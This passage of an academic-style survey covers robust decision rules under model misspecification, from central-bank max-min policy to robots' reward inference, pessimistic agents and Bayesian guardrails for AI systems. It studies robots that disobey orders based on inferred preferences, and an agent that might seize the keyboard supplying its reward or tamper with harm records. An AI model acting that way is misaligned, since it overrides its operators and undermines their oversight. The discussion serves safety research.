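The bank knows only a range for *α* and a range for *γ*, which together form a rectangle of possible models. For any response *f*, the worst model is the one in which *γ* − *αf* is furthest from zero, and that model is always at a corner of the rectangle.

For example, suppose *α* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, *γ* lies between 0.6 and 1, and *λ* and the variance of the shock are both 1. In the relevant corner, inflation is most persistent and output affects inflation least.

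| Response | Loss in the central model (*α* = 0.4, *γ* = 0.8) | Loss at the corner (*α* = 0.2, *γ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the central model, *f* = 0.48 | 1.95 | 6.76 |
| Max-min, *f* = 0.90 | 2.25 | 5.52 |

The max-min bank responds almost twice as strongly. If these were the only two models, the stronger response would have the lower expected loss only if the corner had a probability above about 19%. Svensson objects that models on the boundary can dominate a bank's policy even if the bank considers them exceedingly unlikely. If the bank in this example raised the upper limit on *γ* from 1 to 1.1, its response would rise from 0.90 to 1.46, however improbable it thought 1.1 was. Svensson therefore considers the assumptions about the boundary crucial, although some economists had presented robust control as needing fewer prior assumptions.

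Robust policy isn't always aggressive. If the bank cares only about inflation, two opposite corners of the set tie for the worst case, and the max-min response is 2, the same as the best response in the central model. Svensson also objects that the bank commits to its policy forever, when it could watch the economy and learn.

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, raises different objections from the one about boundaries. The first is that the max-min rule can lead someone into a set of bets that loses money for certain. Suppose the person who values each bet on urn B at $40 owns a bet on black and a bet on red, which together pay exactly $100. Someone offers $41 for one bet and later $41 for the other. Judging each offer separately, the person accepts both and ends up with $82. They would refuse if they considered both bets together, so the objection mainly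 concerns a bank that applies the rule afresh to each decision. Committing to one policy avoids the problem but limits learning in the way Svensson describes.

Sims is willing to use the max-min rule as a shortcut for constructing a prior (a set of probabilities for the models). The bank should then ask whether it believes those probabilities, and discard the result if they make no sense. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, carried out this kind of check with four models that the European Central Bank used for policy analysis. They found that full insurance against the worst model reduced expected performance only moderately, but that the priors that would justify the same policy strongly favoured one model. A bank that didn't share those priors might still want the insurance, since the loss in expected performance was fairly small.

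Sims's larger complaint is that the sets are too narrow. The studies he reviews vary the coefficients of linear approximations to the economy but leave out doubts he considers more important, about whether inflation affects output in the long run and how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral that the central bank can't stop. The studies also ignore that interest rates can't fall far below zero and that government budgets play a role in determining prices. They treat output above its normal level as being as harmful as output below it. A central bank could guard against every model in such a set and still be unprepared for the main danger.

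### Choosing *θ* by what the data could reveal

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, exclude far-fetched models by asking how easily a statistician with as much data as the decision-maker could distinguish the worst-case model from the baseline. The statistician picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the case where the baseline is true and the case where the worst-case model is true. It is 50% if the models are indistinguishable and close to zero if the statistician almost always picks correctly. The decision-maker should choose *θ* so that the worst-case model remains hard to distinguish from the baseline.

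This method gives a clear answer in the example of the 1% loss. Suppose the loss either happens or doesn't each year, independently of other years.

| Years of data | Detection error at *θ* = 20 (tilted to 60%) | Detection error at *θ* = 50 (tilted to 7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 37% |
| 20 | Below 0.01% | 21% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 11% |

A bank with 20 years of data should reject *θ* = 20, because a disaster that happened in most years would have been obvious, but it has no such reason to reject *θ* = 50.

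In the simplest version of Anderson and colleagues' model, the worst case changes the average of the random shocks but not their volatility. The size of the change is inversely proportional to *θ*. If the change is constant and the bank has 50 years of quarterly data, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations per quarter would leave a detection error of about 10%, so small persistent errors can go unnoticed for decades. Anderson and colleagues give the same reason for not waiting to learn, since their decision-maker discounts the future and the data needed to settle the question would arrive too late to be worth much.

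The method answers part of Svensson's objection, since it excludes models that the available data would clearly contradict. But a model that is hard to rule out may still be improbable. If the data can't exclude a harmful shift of 0.18 standard deviations, they can't exclude a helpful one of the same size either, and the bank plans only for the harmful one. The bank may also have theoretical reasons to doubt such a shift. The detection test ignores those reasons, but cutting off hypotheses by their posterior weight, as some pessimistic agents do, would take them into account. The result also depends on the threshold. With 50 years of data, *θ* = 50 passes if the bank requires a detection error of at least 10%, but fails if it requires 20%.

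Detection errors are even less of an answer to Sims's criticism. Tilting changes the probabilities of outcomes in the baseline model, but it can't add an outcome to which the model gives zero probability, or correct the utility function. If the bank wrongly treats high output as harmful, no choice of *θ* will fix the mistake.

Anderson and colleagues also use their theory to explain asset prices, because investors who distrust their models should demand more compensation for risk. Evidence that investors behave this way would support the theory as a description of their behavior but, as Sims argues, wouldn't show that a central bank ought to do the same.

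### A penalty for leaving the set

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the penalty with an admissible set. The set, *Q*, contains what they call structured models, which have some scientific or economic motivation. The decision-maker suspects that all of them are wrong and therefore also considers every other distribution, at a cost. The score of a policy is

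*V* = min over all *p* of [E*ₚ*(*u*) + *C*(*p*, *Q*)],

where *C*(*p*, *Q*) is the distance from *p* to the nearest structured model. If the distance is *θ* times relative entropy, the decision-maker can tilt each structured model separately and take the lowest of the resulting scores.

When the penalty for leaving *Q* is infinite, only the structured models count, and the criterion becomes the max-min rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that this is the only case in which the decision-maker always prefers one policy to another if it has higher expected utility under every structured model. They call such a decision-maker neutral towards misspecification. On this view, the max-min rule guards against uncertainty about which model in the set is right, but not against the possibility that all of them are wrong.

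The criterion rests on two rankings, an approach that *Objective and Subjective Rationality* introduced. The first requires all the models to agree, as in Bewley's model, and the second uses the max-min rule to compare options that the first leaves unranked. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply the same idea after penalizing each model for possible misspecification. Their 2025 version explains that imposing certainty-independence on the first ranking would make the decision maker neutral towards misspecification. That axiom prevents caution from depending on the size of the stakes, whereas exponential tilting makes people more cautious as the possible loss grows.

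This extra caution can limit the damage from a misspecified set. Let *t* be the true distribution. For any policy, *V* is the minimum of a set of numbers that includes E*ₜ*(*u*) + *C*(*t*, *Q*), so the true expected utility is at least *V* − *C*(*t*, *Q*). In the earlier example with three goods, the possible shortfall grew as the optimizer gained options. Here *C*(*t*, *Q*) is the same for every option, so adding options can only improve the lower bound.

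Suppose an investment earns 1 per unit staked in a normal year and loses 20 per unit in a disaster. The probability of disaster is 1% in one structured model and 2% in the other, but the true probability is 8%. The penalized criterion uses relative entropy with *θ* = 50.

| Largest stake allowed | Max-min stake | True expected result | Penalized stake | True expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
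| 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 10 | −6.8 | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | −68 | 2.1 | −1.5 |

The largest possible stake is best under both structured models, so the max-min investor always takes it. The penalized investor stops at a stake of 2.1, because beyond that even a modest error in the models could do too much damage. Both investors lose money on average, but only the max-min investor's losses keep growing as the limit on the stake rises.

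This protection works only if the distance is finite. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require the distance to be zero only when two distributions are identical. With relative entropy and similar measures, the distance is infinite if *p* allows an event that the structured model rules out. If both models had given disaster a probability of zero, the penalized investor would also have staked 100, with an expected loss of 68. The criterion therefore protects against wrong probabilities, but still not against Sims's missing possibilities.

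The choice of distance also affects how cautious the investor is. The 2021 draft describes an alternative based on squared differences, which often amounts to subtracting a multiple of the variance from the expected utility. The two measures nearly agree for small departures from a model, but in the example, switching to the alternative with the same *θ* raises the stake from 2.1 to 3.4, because it penalizes large departures differently. Someone also has to choose *Q*, and Svensson's objection applies to that choice too, because with relative entropy the lowest score still comes from an extreme structured model, here the one with a 2% chance of disaster.

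Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also assume that the distance between two distributions stays the same when the set changes. Adding a structured model can then only lower the best available score, as it does under the max-min rule. They concede that this assumption isn't innocuous, since a decision-maker with a richer set of models might reasonably worry less about misspecification. Raising *θ* as the set grows would reflect this, and could make a larger set more valuable.

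The *Review of Economic Studies* published Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' paper in June 2025. The published version takes the set of models *Q* as given, for example the climate models available to a policymaker, and adds a more general criterion that includes a Bayesian form. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) tries to separate the kinds of caution more fully, with one component for a person's uncertainty about the models, another for their attitude to that uncertainty and a third for their fear that all the models are wrong. A bank could then worry about misspecification without having to plan for the worst model in its set.

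*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) applies the criterion to games in which players' beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. A central bank can have the same problem, because if it avoids a policy for fear of the worst case, it won't collect the data that might show the fear was mistaken.

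## Robots that infer goals from people, and how the true goal drops out of the set

Central banks choose which models to guard against largely by judgement. A robot that works with people can instead build its admissible set from evidence, using inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with many candidate value functions, which roboticists call reward functions, and gives more weight to those that better explain what people do. This should remove far-fetched candidates and so make the worst case more reasonable. But it can also remove the true values, and it can't add them if the designer left them out.

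### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a reward function that a designer has written. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well there. The robot later comes across lava, which she never considered. If it follows her function literally, it may drive straight through the lava. The proposed robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants, given the maps she tested it on.

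Each candidate *w* is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. A route's score is the weighted sum of its features. Let *p* be the function Alice wrote, and let *φₚ* be the average features of the routes the robot takes on the training maps when it follows *p*. If Alice really wants *w*, the probability that she writes *p* is

P(*p* | *w*) = e^(*βw*·*φₚ*) / *Z*(*w*).

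Here *β* measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a weight for each candidate.

No training map contains lava, so the formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero, including inside *Z*. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from what Alice wrote. If it began by treating every lava weight from −10 to 10 as equally likely, it still does.

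The robot draws a sample of reward functions from this distribution and applies the max-min rule to the sample. Suppose each dirt square scores −1. The direct route crosses four dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour crosses ten dirt squares. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximized the average score would compare −4 with −10 and drive through the lava. If the sample includes a lava weight of −10, the direct route's lowest score is −24, and the robot using the max-min rule takes the detour.

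The rule also needs a reference point. Adding the same amount to every route's features never changes the ranking under any one function, but it can change the max-min choice. For example, if the designer shifts the features so that one route's are all zero, that route scores zero under every function, and the robot takes it unless another route scores above zero under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with average behaviour in training. They also found that letting the worst-case function differ from square to square worked better than using one for the whole route, probably because no single sampled function then had to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

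In simulations on maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written function literally. In another test, two sensors had always agreed during training, but one now registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected rather than to the lava.

A harder version had no lava detector. Each type of terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, and the simulated designer fitted a reward function to examples of grass, dirt and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because some of the functions that fitted the training maps penalized lava's measurements. Both robots did worse when the designer first sorted every square into one of the three known types. The classifier could label lava as target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had a harder inference problem, because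 it had to find linear functions of the raw measurements that accounted for routes planned on the sorted terrain.

### Why the robot needs a weight for lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation to the true reward function. They say this would probably fail if terrain were described by its red, green and blue values. For example, suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. Any linear function of the three values gives the target the sum of the lava score and the grass score. If it rewards the target and penalizes grass, it must score lava even higher than the target. Every candidate that fits Alice's aims in training does this, so taking the worst case over them doesn't help.

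When some of the candidate goals penalize lava, the robot avoids it, but the same caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes as known the reward function the designer wrote, the other reward functions the designer could have chosen, and how the robot behaves under each. It also assumes that someone has specified the features in advance. Errors in such assumptions can exclude the true values from the set.

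### Missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The person knows the true weights on the actions' features but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that ranks highest under its estimate, even if this means disobeying. If the robot's model includes the right features, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys, because many orders together reveal more about the person's preferences than the latest one.

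When the robot's list of features was incomplete, it disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these two features make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot never follows an order to take it, even when the person wants it because of a third feature missing from the robot's list.

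Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm than missing ones. They made the robot more obedient, but it still eventually reached the greatest possible advantage over blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. However, their robot acts on a single best estimate. Under the max-min rule, adding features with unknown weights also makes the robot more timid, because any of them could be as harmful as lava.

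*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports a related problem with a real robot arm. People pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but none of the robot's candidate goals included the cup's angle. The pushes also changed the arm's height slightly, and with a standard learning method, the robot inferred that people cared about the distance to the table. In the earlier model, an optimizer reduced the attributes that its proxy omitted. Here the omission also distorts what the robot learns about the features it does have.

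### A wrong list of options

Even if the true values are among the candidates, the robot can misread the evidence. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, without noticing a cheaper packet on the shelf that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

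The robot uses a common model called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. Suppose one candidate goal scores the cheap packet 1 point higher and another scores the flashy packet 1 point higher. The shopper would buy the flashy packet 27% of the time under the first candidate and 73% of the time under the second. Each purchase of the flashy packet therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second candidate by about 2.7, so after five purchases it leads by about 148 to 1. But if the shopper never notices the cheap packet, these purchases are no evidence of which packet the shopper would prefer.

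Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four simulated maps, with the true reward function always among the robot's candidates. The simulated person chose a route to demonstrate from one list, while the robot assumed the choice came from a different list. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct list.

| Relation between the lists | Mean regret | Highest regret |
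|---|---|---|
| Lists partly overlap, and both include the best route | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| The robot's list contains all the person's routes, plus the best one | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Lists partly overlap, and only the robot's includes the best route | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most errors did no damage. The very large losses came when the person's demonstration was the worst route on the robot's list. For example, a person with only bad routes available might choose the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that the person wants a long route with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth.

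Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a long list of options, which makes this last kind of mismatch less likely. That seems reasonable on average, but it wouldn't have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long.

### A wrong model of how people choose

The robot also needs a rule that connects people's values to their behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse the three most common rules. The simplest assumes that people always choose the best policy. Boltzmann rationality assumes that they make mistakes, but make worse mistakes less often. Maximum causal entropy assumes that they trade off reward against randomness in their behaviour. Real behaviour is more complicated than any of these, so Skalse and Abate ask which departures each rule can tolerate.

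They count a departure from the assumed rule as harmless if the robot still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that, for a rule that passes this test when it is correct, a departure is harmless only if people behave exactly as the rule predicts for some equivalent reward function. Misjudging how error-prone people are can meet this condition, because it may only rescale the inferred rewards. In a simulation model by Milli and colleagues, a robot that used the best-fitting weights took the same actions even if it was wrong about the person's error rate.

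Misjudging how patient people are is more serious. Suppose someone values a treat that comes one step later at 80% of its worth, and they choose a treat worth 1 now over a different treat one step later. Their choice shows that the later treat is worth less than 1.25. A robot that assumes they value later treats at 90% will conclude that it is worth less than 1.11. If the later treat is worth 1.2, the robot has ruled out the true value after a single observation.

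A smaller error about patience would do less damage in that example, but not in general. Suppose a candidate reward function gives a reward of 950 for entering a side room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, the round trip is worth exactly zero, so watching people who ignore the room can't rule this function out. If the correct figure is 6%, the round trip is worth 10, and a robot that maximized the function would keep visiting the room for no reason.

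*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a very wide class of rules can't guarantee accurate inference when there are errors, however small, in the observed behaviour, the discount for delay or the model of the environment. Inference may still usually work, but a designer who uses the max-min rule wants a guarantee, and these results show how hard it is to get one from behaviour alone.

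### Learning settles on the nearest wrong hypothesis

More evidence may not correct these mistakes. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when all the hypotheses are wrong, learning by Bayes' rule still concentrates, under fairly general conditions, on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. The learner grows more confident in that hypothesis even if it describes the world poorly.

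For example, suppose a person picks A over B half the time, but one hypothesis says they pick A 20% of the time and the other says 70%. In 50 typical observations, the person picks A 25 times and B 25 times. The odds in favour of the second hypothesis are then

(0.7 × 0.3)²⁵ / (0.2 × 0.8)²⁵ ≈ 900 to 1.

After another 50 observations like these, the odds favor the 70% hypothesis by about 800,000 to 1. A robot that keeps only hypotheses with substantial weight will soon keep only that one.

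This can make the robot's decisions worse. Suppose it can take a bet that pays 1 if the person picks A and costs 1.5 if they pick B. The expected payment is −1 under the 20% hypothesis and 0.25 under the 70% hypothesis, so a robot that follows the max-min rule refuses at first. After 50 observations, it considers only the 70% hypothesis and accepts, even though the true expected payment is −0.25.

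The original pair of hypotheses protected the robot, although neither was correct. The true probability of 50% is a mixture of 20% and 70%, and the score under a mixture is never lower than the score under its worst member, so the first guarantee was valid. The robot lost that guarantee when it assumed only one hypothesis could be correct and discarded the other.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

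Odds of 900 to 1 only compare the two hypotheses with each other. If the person picked A 70% of the time, the chance of 25 or fewer A's in 50 choices would be about one in 400. The robot could calculate this and treat it as a sign that both hypotheses may be wrong.

Bobu and colleagues build this kind of check into the learning process. Their robot estimates a confidence level for each candidate along with its weight. High confidence means the person's behaviour closely follows the candidate, and zero confidence means the behaviour looks random. In the example above, a hypothesis that the person chooses at random would lead the 70% hypothesis by about 78 to 1. When confidence is zero for every candidate, the input doesn't favour any of them, so the robot keeps its initial beliefs. It can then ignore the input, or stop and ask for an explanation.

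Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on demonstrations by 12 people, who each guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate goals covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot reached the right conclusion with high confidence in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for, it had low confidence in every candidate.

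In a second study, 12 other participants corrected the arm while it moved. When the robot had no feature for what they were correcting, the new method had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed confidence level. The two methods performed about equally well when the robot had the feature.

The check can leave the robot too confident or too doubtful. When the person started from a different position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from people's bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that these people wanted to protect the laptop. People who wanted the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure even though it had the right feature. Using all 12 demonstrations together resolved the doubt.

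A robot that falls back on its original beliefs can avoid discarding the true values because of misleading evidence, but it doesn't learn the feature it was missing. The robot that ignores a puzzling correction still doesn't know that people want to keep coffee off their clothes. Bobu and colleagues also note that a larger, more flexible set of candidates makes misspecification harder to detect, because some candidate will fit almost any single input.

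Milli and colleagues propose a simpler check for their robot. It obeys the first ten orders and calculates, for each one, whether the weights that best fit that order alone would lead to the same action. With the right features, they almost always should. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing.

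### Work since 2025

These experiments used a few features that researchers chose by hand. Systems that learn from human judgements now often use thousands of features that a neural network has learned, so they are less likely to miss something because nobody listed it. The assumptions about how people choose have changed less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of language-model training, describes the Bradley–Terry model as still widely used. Under this model, which applies Boltzmann rationality to pairs, the larger the difference in score between two answers, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one.

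The standard version also assumes that all judges share the same reward function. Suppose 70% of judges always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer answer B. The model fits a score difference of about 0.85, as if everyone mildly preferred A but often made mistakes. None of its candidate reward functions describes two groups with opposite tastes. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias the learned rewards and produce systems that serve the intended users poorly. Some recent methods therefore learn separate reward functions for different people or groups.

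Liu and colleagues also report two 2025 approaches to misspecification. One remains accurate in the long run if either its model of people's preferences or its model of the reference policy is correct. The other applies the max-min rule again, optimizing for the worst case over small changes to the preference data. Its protection depends on whether those changes include the actual error.

Another response is to collect better evidence. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have a robot compare several demonstrations of the same task. A feature that people consistently control varies little between demonstrations, so if a feature varies widely, the demonstrations may not show what people want. The robot explains in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the true rewards significantly better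 than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations. It should help most when the robot already represents a feature that people have neglected to demonstrate, because it can't measure variation in a feature it doesn't represent.

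## Pessimistic agents that ignore hypotheses with too little support

An agent that follows the max-min rule must decide which hypotheses to guard against. It can rank them by posterior probability and take the worst case only over those near the top. A far-fetched hypothesis then no longer determines its choice, but the agent still guards against several plausible ones.

### Cohen and Hutter's agent

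Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent of this kind. Its hypotheses are world models. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, a world model assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. At every step, the agent:

1. updates each model's weight using the latest observation and reward;
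2. ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their joint weight exceeds a threshold *β*, such as 0.95;
3. scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any kept model gives it, counting later rewards for less, and picks the plan with the highest score;
4. either follows that plan or lets a mentor, such as a person, choose the action.

The agent needs a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration, so it might never learn that its worst-case assumptions were wrong. To decide whether to defer, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, each with probability proportional to its weight, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds the guaranteed value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if the guaranteed value is zero.

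Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the chance that it defers falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. For any value of *β*, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

### Where to put the cut

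Suppose a delivery robot has to get a parcel across a frozen river. It has three world models, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Plan | Ice and bridge both sound (0.90) | Ice too thin (0.09) | Ice too thin, bridge unsound (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Take the bridge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wait for a boat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The threshold determines which plan the robot chooses.

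| *β* | Models kept | Plan chosen | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | One | Cross the ice | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | Two | Take the bridge | 0.7 |
| 0.995 | All three | Wait for a boat | 0.3 |

A robot that maximized the weighted average would cross the ice, with an expected score of 0.91. At *β* = 0.95, the robot is more careful, but it doesn't let a model with a weight of 1% keep it off the bridge. This addresses Svensson's complaint about very unlikely models, which the detection-error test only partly addressed.

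But if the bridge is unsound, the robot drives onto it expecting at least 0.7 and gets 0. A silly hypothesis and a true one that has had little chance to be tested can both have a weight of 0.01, and the cut treats them alike. The designer also chooses *β*. The robot crosses the bridge at any value from 0.90 to just under 0.99, but waits at 0.99.

### Avoiding events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is that, if *β* is high enough, the agent will probably never cause a given event before the mentor has. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or tell it which events are bad.

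The theorem assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's models and starts with positive weight. It also assumes that the agent's models include all those a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory, and that a program could recognize the event within similar limits.

The proof uses an odd variant of the true model *m*. The variant, *m′*, makes the same predictions as *m* until the event happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. While the event hasn't happened, no evidence can favour *m* over *m′*, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The weight of *m* is also unlikely to fall far, since the chance that a true model's weight ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. A high enough *β* therefore probably keeps *m′* in the set for good. Any plan that would cause the event then has a guaranteed value of zero, so the agent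 either prefers another plan or defers to the mentor. If *w*(*m′*) is the starting weight of *m′*, the probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*(*m′*).

If *m′* starts with a weight of one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires *β* to be at least 0.9999999. The cut is meant to remove implausible extremes, but the agent's safety depends on keeping one of them, the hypothesis that all reward will stop after the event. At *β* = 0.95, the agent would probably drop that hypothesis and lose the protection.

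The theorem also applies equally to disasters and welcome novelties, such as the first cure for a disease. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. It might never become much better than a person. A commenter on the post calls the agent an odd sort of conservative, because even extreme circumstances can't lead it to take extreme action.

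### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar idea in a guardrail, a separate program that checks an AI system's proposed actions and rejects any that seem too dangerous. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory of the world. If that member is in the minority, a vote may approve a harmful action. The highest estimate of harm from any member is always a safe upper bound, but relying on it gives implausible theories as much influence as credible ones. The guardrail therefore takes each theory's weight into account.

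In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and the theory with the highest product is the cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate.

To prove this, let *w* and *h* be the true theory's weight and probability of harm, and *w′* and *h′* those of the cautious theory. The cautious theory has the highest product of weight and probability of harm, so *w′h′* ≥ *wh*. With enough independent data, the true theory has the largest weight, so *w* ≥ *w′*. Then *wh′* ≥ *w′h′* ≥ *wh*, and therefore *h′* ≥ *h*.

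Suppose three theories with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 put the chance of harm at 1%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying each weight by its chance of harm gives 0.009, 0.045 and 0.009. The second product is the largest, so the bound is that theory's 50%, while the weighted average is only 6.3%. If the first theory is true, the bound is well above the real risk of 1%. If the third is true, the real risk is 90% and the bound fails, because the true theory hasn't yet overtaken the others. The result guarantees that the true theory will eventually overtake them, but doesn't say how soon.

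An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data usually aren't independent, and the true theory may never gain the largest weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep every theory whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of the probability of harm among the theories it keeps. If *α* is below *δ* times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, this estimate is an upper bound on the true probability of harm at every step.

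This result is stronger than the one for independent data in that it applies from the first observation. But it allows a chance *δ* of failure, and choosing *α* requires knowing roughly how much weight the unknown true theory started with. If that weight was 1% and *δ* is 10%, *α* must be below 0.001. All three theories in the example then stay in the set, and the bound rises to 90%.

The guardrail also applies this cut to each theory separately. Suppose one theory has 80% of the weight and 200 others have 0.1% each. At *α* = 0.05, the guardrail drops all 200, even though together they have a fifth of the weight. Cohen and Hutter's rule with *β* = 0.95 would keep about 150 of them.

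### An experiment with exploding machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count. A machine's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each payout varies randomly around that average. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent prefers machines with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to explode. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, and a game lasts at most 25 rounds.

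The guardrail rejects any machine whose estimated chance of exploding is above a threshold. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that knew the hidden list almost eliminated explosions when the threshold was low. At a threshold of 10%, even this guardrail allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

When *α* was close to 1, the guardrail for dependent data rejected few machines, and explosions were frequent. When *α* was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as the one for dependent data with a low *α*, although the data weren't independent.

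With large values of *α*, the guardrail also usually underestimated the danger of machines with a true 50% chance of exploding. It did often overestimate danger, but mainly for safer machines.

Each hidden list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once *α* exceeds about 0.001. A designer who chose a larger *α* because it works well in practice would be relying on tests instead of the proof. The test conditions were also favourable, since the true list was always among the 1,024 theories.

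### Rewards and records as proxies

Goodhart's law can still apply if the agent's reward is only a proxy for what people want. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type in its reward on a keyboard. In one model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on which keys are pressed. An agent that gave enough weight to the second model might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would give this plan a low worst-case score, because it would expect the plan to leave the operators dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal, inconclusive argument, and Cohen's post suggests that it needs a much lower *β* than the theorem does.

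Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, two theories fit the data equally well: that the guardrail should predict harm, and that it should predict *recorded* harm. With a small enough *α*, the guardrail will probably keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

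In both cases, the agent can act without working out which hypothesis is right, but one of the hypotheses it keeps must describe what people care about.

### What the threshold means when every model is wrong

A threshold of 0.99 means a 99% chance that the truth is in the set only if the truth is among the hypotheses and the starting weights are reasonable. If every hypothesis is wrong, then by Berk's result the weights usually concentrate on the one nearest the truth, and the threshold excludes the rest.

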